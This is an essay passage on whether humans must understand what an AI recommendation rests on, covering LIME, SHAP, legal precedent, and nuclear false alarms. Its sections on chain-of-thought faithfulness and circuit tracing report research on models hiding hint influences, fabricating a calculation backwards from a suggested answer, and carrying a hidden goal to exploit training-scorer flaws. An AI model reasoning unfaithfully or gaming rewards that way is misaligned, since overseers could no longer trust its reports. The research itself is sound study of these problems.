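Babic and colleagues defend justification by distinguishing motivating reasons from normative ones. They imagine that John suspects he has a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood to save himself a trip to the doctor, knowing that the blood service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to find out and his belief that the service will tell him make up his motivating reason, which fully explains why he gave blood. It doesn't justify donating, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. That risk is a normative reason against donating, even if John never thought of it.

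Babic and colleagues think that people who ask for an explanation of software's output want motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to the output, and can't get them from a complex model. In their view, programs such as LIME and SHAP, which generate explanations of another model's outputs after the fact, are meant to supply these reasons but provide only rationalisations. They would rather ask people for normative reasons, the ones that justify a decision, which people can give without looking inside the model.

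Babic and colleagues' main example is a queue for kidney transplants. A patient called Tom wants to know why an algorithm has placed him near the bottom. A good answer would compare him with the other patients on how badly each needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of healthy life it would give. The answer might also have to respect absolute limits, such as a rule that race must never count. They then describe a queue that would be very hard to defend. The first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health. The next 50 go to Black patients aged 21 to 30, all in good health, and Tom is 57th. Tom can see that something is wrong with this queue without examining the software.

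Less extreme queues are harder to judge from outside. Suppose Tom is 57th in a mixed queue, just below patients whose need is slightly greater than his. A doctor could defend his place on medical grounds, yet the algorithm might still have marked him down for being Black. Someone who cares only about the result might accept this, but someone who holds that race must never enter the calculation can't tell from the medical argument whether it did. Babic and colleagues also suggest that a racially unequal queue might be justifiable if a coin toss had produced it. But to use that defence, somebody has to know there was a coin toss. A justification that appeals to how a decision was made therefore requires some knowledge of the basis.

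They give another example to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust in it. A fully transparent method of allocating organs is fair, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who learned of this rule would trust the method less. But the example also shows why understanding is valuable. A hospital could probably justify each sports-car driver's slightly lower place on medical grounds, so people would discover the rule only by inspecting the algorithm or comparing a great many patients.

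Babic and colleagues also want people to justify the whole distribution of expected benefits and harms that results from using a system, not just a single recommendation. Examining that distribution can reveal problems that no single case would. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if staff more often fail to recognise illness in Black patients. A doctor who had what looked like good grounds for each refusal might never notice the pattern.

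The broader standard can also be easier to meet. A hospital might justify the sepsis system because it saves many lives and leads to only a few needless prescriptions, even though the doctor has no independent reason to treat the patient in front of her. Babic and colleagues would trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable in their sense. Unlike the indirect reading, their standard lets a model's track record count toward that trust.

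Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, puts even less weight on the reasons for individual decisions. She thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you. If automated decisions consistently favour the rich, people can object to that result without knowing what caused it. She therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. She admits it is unclear how well this would serve other aims of explanation, such as showing people what they could change to get a better result. Her approach suits a regulator who can examine thousands of decisions, but it doesn't help a doctor decide about one patient.

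### Judges and agencies

Babic and colleagues compare an AI system to a trial judge. When a party appeals, the higher court generally accepts the trial judge's findings of fact and asks whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound. It doesn't ask whether she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. If her reasons are good, her decision stands, even though she may not know herself what led her to it.

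The comparison is incomplete, because the trial judge gave reasons and the appeal court holds her to them. The sepsis system gives no reasons, or gives an explanation that may not be faithful, so somebody else has to supply them. American courts have had to decide when one body may supply reasons for another's decision, and they treat lower courts and government agencies differently.

The leading case on agencies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had approved a plan to reorganise a holding company. While the Commission was considering the company's plans, its officers and directors had bought some of its preferred stock. The approved plan required them to give up that stock at cost plus interest, while other holders could convert theirs into stock in the new company. The Commission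 said it was applying principles that courts had already established, and it expressly did not find that the officers had abused their position. The Supreme Court held that those principles didn't support the order. Other findings might have justified it, but the Commission hadn't made them, and the Court refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission hadn't used.

When a lower court reaches the right result for a wrong reason, by contrast, a higher court can affirm the result on other grounds. The difference depends on who has the authority to make the missing judgement. Appeal judges can answer a question of law themselves, so sending the case back to the lower court would waste time. But Congress had given the Commission the job of deciding what safeguards investors needed in a reorganisation, so the judges could not make that judgement for it.

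The Commission then reconsidered the case. It heard no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in 1945, according to the appeal court's later opinion in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. This time it gave different reasons, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. Although the officers still lost, the first ruling mattered because the body with the authority to make the judgement had now actually made it, and had committed itself to grounds that others could challenge.

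By the same test, a person may substitute her own grounds for a machine's if she is competent and authorised to make the whole judgement without it. The sepsis doctor passes because she can examine the patient, interpret the signs and prescribe, so it doesn't matter for this patient that the system relied on a ward code. The admissions officer doesn't know how to weigh grades against test results, so she can't substitute her own grounds. The model put Ana ahead of Ben, and nothing the officer says about Ana's grades justifies that ranking. Her position is closer to *Chenery*, so the ranking should be judged only on the grounds that produced it. If nobody can state those grounds, the school shouldn't rely on the ranking.

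However, *Chenery* is closer to the strong version of the indirect reading than to the direct reading. The Court looked at the grounds the Commission had recorded, not at its members' private motives, but the Commission needed to have its reasons when it acted.

### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Another argument against the direct reading is that people don't meet its standard either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions face an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate the transparency of human ones. Hill sets out their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* in order to oppose it. Its premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Bonezzi and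 colleagues (2022) point out that judges, recruiters and physicians often don't explain how they reach their judgements, and report three experiments suggesting that people do demand less transparency from humans than from algorithms.

There is also good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. The psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed volunteers photographs of two faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give some of them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

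This doesn't show that software should be held to the same low standard as people. If doctors explain their decisions badly, a hospital could just as well require better explanations from them. A model's fault can also affect patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's odd habit affects only her own patients. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than humans in two kinds of situation.

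A justification might also be enough because giving a reason can shape what a person does next. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, volunteers who saw the same pair of faces again tended to choose the one they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. Their reasons were a false account of their first choice, but their later choices fitted those reasons. A doctor who tells her colleagues that she prescribed antibiotics because of raised lactate is under similar pressure to be consistent. If she prescribes them the next day for a patient with normal lactate and no other signs, her colleagues can ask her why. An explanation that a second program attaches to a model's output does nothing to make the model's later outputs consistent with it.

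The argument from human opacity also gives the indirect reading less support than it might seem. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli holds that machines in human roles should, as a rule, meet the same standards as people. If a city council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that mattered most, such as protecting nearby parks, rather than see scans of the councillors' brains. But Zerilli also requires that those considerations were "in fact operative", and proposes testing this by whether they let people predict what the system would do in other cases. This test is very close to asking the sepsis doctor what would have changed the alert. Zerilli's version of the argument therefore favours a modest form of the direct reading, in which the explanation is short and simplified but still lets people predict the machine's behaviour.

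The photograph experiment is a bigger problem for the indirect reading than for the direct one, because the indirect reading relies on the human's reasons, and the experiment suggests that she may not know what they are.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose the sepsis doctor reads the lactate result and sincerely writes in her notes that she prescribed antibiotics because of it, although the alert had already convinced her. The lactate result was a good reason to prescribe them, but it wasn't why she did. Philosophers make the same distinction about beliefs, since a person can have excellent evidence for something and still believe it only on a hunch.

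Babic and colleagues could reply that this is a criticism of the doctor and not of the treatment, since the patient needed antibiotics and got them. That seems right for this patient. But their comparison with judges suggests that the reply is incomplete, because they accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. A bribed judge might write an excellent opinion and reach the correct verdict, but she would have reached the same verdict if the law had favoured the other side.

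The doctor's motives matter for the same reason. Suppose the system flags two patients because of the ward code, and only the first has any signs of infection, such as raised lactate. A doctor who acts on the signs treats only the first patient, while a doctor who acts on the alert treats both. Their notes on the first patient could be identical. The doctor who acts on the alert is like Robbins's chess player, who made a good move for a reason that wouldn't help with the next one.

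The strong version of the indirect reading avoids this objection by requiring that the doctor's grounds actually guide her. But then the hospital still has to find out what a decision was based on, the doctor's instead of the machine's. It can't rely on her notes or even her honest answer, so it would have to observe what she does when the system recommends antibiotics for a patient who shows no sign of needing them.

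## Can a human find out what a recommendation rests on?

A hospital can copy every number inside the sepsis system and repeat any of the system's computations exactly, whereas it can't inspect a doctor's brain to see why she prescribed antibiotics. It is hard to turn the system's numbers into an account that is short enough for a person to use and still true. Unless somebody can do that, doctors can't provide what the direct reading requires.

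### Models that people can read

The surest way to know a model's basis is to choose a model simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should do this for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque models. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree that readable models give people what they want from an explanation, but warn that they can cost accuracy. Babic and Cohen's main example is an imaginary law school that predicts an applicant's future grades from her college grade average (GPA) and her score on the admission test (LSAT):

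predicted grade = β₀ + β₁ × GPA + β₂ × LSAT

The school admits everyone with a predicted grade of at least 3.7. A formula calculates the prediction from two numbers, and the formula is itself the explanation. Nobody needs to test whether the explanation is faithful, because it is the same computation that produced the prediction. A rejected applicant can use the formula to work out exactly what LSAT score would have got her in.

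Babic and Cohen invented data for 150 students to show how much accuracy the school might lose by using the formula. The formula misclassified nine students, while a small neural network, which could draw a curved boundary, misclassified six. Because the data are invented, the example shows only how a loss of accuracy can arise. The readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built was no less accurate than a random forest. But its inputs were items such as asthma and age, which mean something to a doctor, whereas the inputs to an X-ray model are the brightness values of pixels. A weighted sum of those values would be fully transparent, but knowing that pixel 40,312 had a weight of 0.003 would not help a doctor, and the sum would probably be bad at detecting pneumonia.

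Babic and Cohen point out that whether a model is readable also depends on the reader. In many simple medical models, the inputs add up on a log-odds scale. A term of 0.7 on that scale doubles the odds, which raises a 10% risk to 18% and a 50% risk to 67%. A doctor who can see the term may still misjudge how much it changed her patient's risk.

### Simple stand-ins for complicated models

A hospital that has already bought a neural network can fit a second, simpler model to the network's outputs and read that instead. One widely used method is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues developed. It starts from a single case. For the man on the surgical ward, it would make many altered copies of his record, some with normal lactate, some with a different ward code, and run each through the sepsis system. It would then look for a simple formula that gives nearly the same outputs, paying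 most attention to the copies that most resemble the real record. As Babic and Cohen set it out, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

ℒ(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*), where ℒ(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]²

Here *f* is the original model, *x* is the real case and *z* is an altered copy. *z*′ describes that copy in terms a person can understand, such as "lactate raised: yes". The weight πₓ(*z*) is larger for copies closer to *x*, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, such as the use of many inputs. The result is a short list of inputs with a weight for each. ℒ serves as a built-in test of faithfulness because it measures how far the stand-in's outputs differ from the original's on similar cases.

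That test covers only a small neighbourhood. In the law-school example, LIME replaces the network's curved boundary with a straight line that almost coincides with it around an LSAT of 165 and a GPA of 3.6. An applicant with an LSAT of 175 who relied on the same line would think a GPA of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires about 3.4. LIME could draw a separate line for her, but then two applicants would have different rules, and neither rule would give the right result for both.

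SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing the gains among players who cooperate. The credit for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The second bracket is the difference that *i* makes when it joins the group, and the first bracket turns these differences into an average over every order in which the inputs could join.

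Suppose two versions of the sepsis system use only lactate and the ward code. SHAP would average over many patients to fill in an unknown input, but to keep the arithmetic short, let a typical patient's value stand in for it. The versions give these risks:

| Inputs known | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Raised lactate | 20% | 30% |
| Ward code | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

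In version A, raised lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. The ward code adds 40 or 60, so its value is 50. These add up to the 70-point rise from 10% to 80%. In version B, lactate always adds 20 points and the ward code always adds 50, so the values are again 20 and 50.

Suppose the system sends an alert whenever the risk exceeds 25%, and porters move the man to an ordinary ward. His risk falls to 20% in version A, which ends the alert, but only to 30% in version B, so the alert stays. SHAP would have given the doctor the same explanation in both cases, with every number correct, so she couldn't have predicted from it whether the move would end the alert.

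Babic and Cohen object that methods such as LIME and SHAP match a model's outputs without showing how the model reached them. They compare these methods to a court clerk explaining to a prisoner why the judge refused him parole. The clerk sees from the morning's cases that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the prisoner's lack of one as the reason. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the results equally well. Babic and Cohen would prefer the clerk to say that nobody knows why the judge decided as she did, but that the decision is defensible on several grounds. That answer is more honest, and it replaces a direct explanation with an indirect one.

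The comparison is too harsh on LIME and SHAP in one respect. The clerk only looked for a pattern in past decisions, but LIME and SHAP change the inputs and record how the model responds. A clerk who could rerun the hearing with the diploma added would learn whether it changed the judge's decision. Similarly, a good stand-in is evidence about which inputs affect the model's output in cases close to this one, though not about the steps between input and output.

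The doctor might do better without a stand-in, by changing the ward code in a copy of the record and running the system again to see whether the alert disappears. Babic and Cohen see limited benefits in letting people try out a model in this way. The test answers the question she faces under the direct reading, but only if she thinks of changing the ward code, and a record may have hundreds of fields. An image or a page of clinical notes has no list of fields to go through.

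### What a language model writes about its reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The model has learned to produce this text as it has learned to produce any other, so the text could be plausible without being a faithful record of the computation. If it were faithful, the doctor could satisfy the direct reading more easily, just by studying the chain of thought.

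Researchers check this with a hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change. The researchers then count how often the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint in the cases where it switched.

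Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of the test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several companies' leading open models of early 2026. Most of the 498 questions covered academic subjects and came from standard tests, and the rest covered graduate-level science. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. When a hint appealed to a user's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

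These scores don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because the scores depend on how faithfulness is measured. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three different programs judge the same reasoning in the 10,276 cases where a hint had changed an answer. A search for telltale phrases counted 74.4% of the cases as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted 69.7% as faithful. For DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, the panel gave 94.8% and Sonnet 74.8%. The models' ranking also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel and seventh under Sonnet.

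The judges disagreed because the phrase search and the panel largely counted reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the hint, while Sonnet was instructed to check whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, the panel counted 97.3% as faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. The direct reading needs Sonnet's stricter standard. Suppose a language model reviews a patient's notes and writes that a consultant suspects sepsis, but that it will assess the case on the evidence. If the consultant's remark in fact determined the model's recommendation, the sentence mentions the remark but misleads the doctor about its influence.

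*Lie to Me* reports that, by a count of keywords, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A hospital that shows its doctors only the final answer would hide most of the acknowledgements. Young also describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A shortcut is like a helpful hint for as long as it works. If the puzzle result carries over to medicine, written reasoning would be least likely to mention the ward code during the years when it gave good results.

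A model with a perfect score on the hint test could still leave out influences that nobody thought to test, because the test only checks whether it acknowledges a cue that researchers planted. A second kind of test alters the reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer didn't depend on the steps that were changed or removed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a study in which the steps stopped influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through. Even a step that does influence the answer may be only part of what produced it.

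### Tracing the computation itself

The remaining approach is to examine what happens inside a model rather than what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Individual neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the neurons, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 5.

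To trace an answer, the researchers start with a prompt and the word the model produced next. They calculate how strongly each active feature affected the other features and that word, discard the weak connections, and manually group features with similar meanings. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps from prompt to answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

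When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

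That reply misdescribes the computation, but it is a sound argument that the answer is 95. Anyone can check every step without trusting the model. It therefore gives the user everything the indirect reading could require, but nothing the direct reading requires. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data and learns to add by a separate process, with nothing in training forcing the two to agree.

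A medical example came closer to what the sepsis doctor needs. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances. Its graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. The pregnancy contributed most to those features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder, the other diagnosis in the graph. A doctor who saw this would know which findings mattered most and which diagnoses the model had been comparing.

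Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and they warn against treating it as evidence that doctors can rely on such tools. In another of their examples, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish two heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether that was why the model proposed it.

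Tracing can also expose false reasoning. The researchers asked for a multiple of the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, and told it they had got 4 by working it out by hand. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but according to the graph, it had worked backwards from the 4 to find an intermediate value that would produce it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the same idea more systematically, building a graph for selected sentences of a model's reasoning so that researchers can compare what it wrote with what it computed.

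### How much of a computation the tracing covers

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One reason is that the replacement doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The difference appears in the graph as "error nodes", which affect the answer but nobody can interpret. The early graphs also left unexplained the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. In the cosine example, the graph showed how the model used the suggested answer but not why it attended to that answer. Later versions of the method also trace part of the attention.

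*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of this research, still lists incompleteness as an unsolved problem. Newer replacements do somewhat better. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested one on 100 prompts with two scores. Its completeness score was 0.902, which means features and words accounted for about 90% of the influence on the important points in the graph, and error nodes for the rest. Its replacement score was 0.617, which means only about 62% of the influence on the answer could be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. The second score is lower because gaps build up along a chain. If a tenth of the influence went missing at every step, 59% would be left after five steps. An existing design of the same size had a replacement score of 0.577, so progress on this measure is real but slow. Neither score measures whether people have labelled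 the features correctly, or whether the replacement reaches its outputs the same way as the original.

Another method from Anthropic produces sentences instead of diagrams. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write a description of an activation, the list of numbers inside a model at a given moment, and a second to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. They trained both models to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals more closely. Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative as the match improved.

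This test is clever because the second model could not rebuild much from a vague description. But a good match shows that the description as a whole carries information about the numbers, not that every sentence in it is true. A description can also be accurate about one moment in the computation but leave out how the model used the information it held then. The researchers write that the explanations "read as plausible interpretations", and without help a reader can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

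### How much must someone understand, and who?

No current method gives a doctor a complete and faithful account of what a large model's recommendation rests on. But the direct reading requires only an account of the cause that made the difference, such as the ward code.

A hospital could use the kind of prediction test Zerilli proposes to check whether an explanation supplies that cause. It could give doctors the explanation, show them altered versions of the patient's record, and ask whether the alert would still appear. If they usually answer correctly, they understand the basis of the recommendation well enough to use it. Doctors given a short formula would pass this test easily, but doctors given the Shapley values in the earlier example would fail, because those values don't distinguish version A from version B.

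How much a pass showed about a doctor's understanding would depend on which records were in the test. Suppose the alert depends on the ward code, but a doctor believes it depends on lactate. If nearly everyone on the surgical ward has raised lactate and hardly anyone elsewhere does, she will still predict the alert almost perfectly. Only a patient with raised lactate on another ward, or normal lactate on the surgical ward, would reveal her mistake. Somebody would have to suspect the ward code before thinking to include such a patient, and a doctor would find that hard in the middle of a shift.

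A specialist auditor has more time and better tools. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that building a graph for one simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful AI processor. Somebody then has to interpret the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their software takes a while to learn to use well. *ADAG* (2026) automates the slowest part by having programs group the parts of a graph and describe each group in plain language. This saves labour, but the reader then needs some reason to think that the descriptions are faithful too.

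Auditors can find things that no user would. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, to exploit known flaws in the software that scores answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning those flaws. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 prompts formatted as a conversation with a user, but in only one of the same 100 without that format. One flaw was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the feature and others like it cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. Unlike an auditor at a hospital, however, the researchers knew the goal before they looked.

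An auditor can also use less reliable evidence than a doctor can. Written reasoning that mentions a bad influence in only half the cases is a poor guide to any one recommendation, but an auditor reviewing 10,000 recommendations would still see the influence mentioned thousands of times. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues that makes a similar case for monitoring models through their reasoning, even though that reasoning isn't fully faithful.

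An auditor understands the system, but the direct reading requires an understanding of this particular recommendation. If the hospital's data team has warned the doctor about the ward code, she can allow for it with the man on the surgical ward, but she can't tell whether tonight's alert depends on the ward code or on some other fault that the team never found. A rule that made auditors responsible for understanding the system would be valuable, but it would differ from one that required the doctor to understand each output. Barez and colleagues list when anyone needs to understand a model's mechanisms as an open problem in their field.

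Developers could also try to narrow the gap by building models that reason more like the people who use them. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that high-stakes decisions often need systems that are accurate, reason similarly to their users and communicate that reasoning faithfully. Its survey found that many users regard this similarity as "essential" when an AI's reasons matter to them. A doctor would find it easier to follow a system that weighed fever, blood pressure and lactate much as she does than one that combined hundreds of unfamiliar patterns.

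Users calling something essential doesn't show that they would make better decisions with it, and the similarity has drawbacks. A system that reasons like a doctor is likely to share her blind spots. It might ignore the slow overnight rise in heart rate for the same reason she did, and its agreement would add little to what she already knew. Similarity would also make a false explanation harder to notice. The model that added 36 and 59 described the method most people would have used, so nothing in its answer gave a reader reason to doubt it.

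## What makes a human's grounds independent of the machine?

A doctor who can't find out what the sepsis alert is based on can still satisfy the indirect reading if she has grounds of her own. But she can easily believe her grounds are independent when they aren't. The alert may have led her to treat a borderline lactate result as worrying. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, she and the system have both relied on the same wrong number.

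### Judgement, data and method

A decision can be independent of a machine in three ways. The doctor's judgement is independent if she forms a view before she sees the recommendation. Her data is independent if she knows something that the system didn't have or didn't process, such as how the man's skin looks and feels. Her method is independent if she checks the answer by a different procedure, such as a blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from his blood.

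Different kinds of independence protect against different mistakes. If the doctor writes down her diagnosis before she opens the alert, the alert can't influence it, but she will still go wrong if she relies on the same mislabelled lactate result as the system. Examining the patient would help, because his temperature and blood pressure don't depend on how the blood sample was labelled. A culture of fresh blood might show that she and the system had both misread the signs.

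Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. Suppose the doctor and the system are each wrong about 10% of patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong about 1% of patients. If half of each one's mistakes come from mislabelled samples that mislead them both, the figure rises to just over 5%. Each is as accurate as before, but the doctor now misses about five times as many wrong recommendations.

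Independent judgement is the easiest of these protections to provide. A hospital only has to hold back the alert until the doctor has recorded her own view, so that the recommendation can't anchor her. But she may then cling to that view: if she has ruled out sepsis, she may dismiss a correct alert. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, cites earlier research in which people accepted fewer recommendations if they had already made an initial decision.

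A doctor can also influence the machine. If she tells a language model that she suspects sepsis and it agrees, it may only be repeating her opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions that make a model stop once it has the facts of a case and ask whether the doctor wants to share her assessment. If she declines, the model produces its own ranked list of diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, before they discuss the case.

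### Nuclear warnings and the need for a second source

Forming a view first doesn't help someone who has nothing to base it on. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) imagines a warning system that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation for a national leader, with no people involved in between. This arrangement would technically satisfy the promise several governments have made to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons. But the leader would know nothing about the supposed attack except what the system reported, so even an hour to think wouldn't give her independent grounds for launching.

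On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House official, about what followed. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had got into the live warning display, an error that became known as the training-tape incident.

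Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged this attack to be real. A realistic training tape supplies exactly the data that sensors would send in a real attack, so somebody has to look outside that data to see that it is false. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that the officers on duty reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, and neither showed an attack. The real sensors were working normally, so the officers only needed a route to them that bypassed the computer with the false data. An AI with such a route might have noticed the mismatch too, so the danger in Lin's automated system comes as much from its single path to the leader as from the AI. The officers also had a ground that no sensor could have supplied. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the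 Real Thing* reports that they were sceptical from the beginning because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

The second route existed by design. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that American satellites detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor, while ground radars tracked the missile itself. Engineers called this "dual phenomenology". Something that fools an infrared detector, such as a bright reflection, is unlikely to fool a radar a few minutes later. The satellites and some of the radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD's computers.

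This arrangement proved useful in June 1980, when a faulty chip at NORAD began randomly putting 2s in messages in place of zeros. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more. Within minutes the officers concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had different figures. But bomber crews had already started their engines, because the duty officer had orders to alert them at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, he had orders in most circumstances to compare NORAD's version with data directly from the sensors.

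Checking whether an attack looked plausible would have been enough in 1980 but not in 1979, when the display showed the kind of attack officers expected. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had little more than plausibility to go on in September 1983, when a new satellite system reported several American launches after sunlight reflected off high clouds. Petrov refused to pass on the alert because, he said later, people don't start a war "with only five missiles". He judged correctly and independently of the system, but had no independent data to check it against. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches. The Soviets apparently then put up more satellites to see the American missile fields from a second angle.

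A second source is also less useful if it secretly depends on the first. Shanahan (2025), a lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in intelligence and surveillance systems may shape what leaders believe without their knowing it. A leader might ask an intelligence agency to confirm a warning, unaware that its analysts had put the same data through a similar model. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask. Under the indirect reading, a leader therefore still needs a small part of the understanding that the direct reading requires. She must know where the model's data came from and which of her other reports use the same data, though not how the model reached its output.

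### Keeping the output away from the decision

Engineers can sometimes build this independence into how people use a system. Buijsman wants people to be able to explain a decision without mentioning the machine, so he would avoid systems whose output has the same content as the decision. He gives three examples in which an opaque system helps with some other part of the work.

The simplest example is a health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues. Software scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those that score high enough. The rest go to an employee, who evaluates them without the software and knows only that they are complicated cases that need human attention. The employee approves many of them. Approved claims need no explanation, and every customer whose claim is rejected can talk to a person who examined it and had reasons for rejecting it.

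The software still affects who gets rejected. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns submit inflated claims, and the software approves 80 from the first town but only 40 from the second. Employees examine the rest and reject them all, 20 from the first town and 60 from the second. Every rejection is justified on independent grounds, yet cheats in the second town are three times as likely to be caught. The insurer could discover this only by looking at the approvals as well. The design also depends on wrong approvals doing little harm. A wrongly approved claim costs the company some money, but a hospital couldn't automatically send home every patient with a low sepsis score and have doctors examine only the others.

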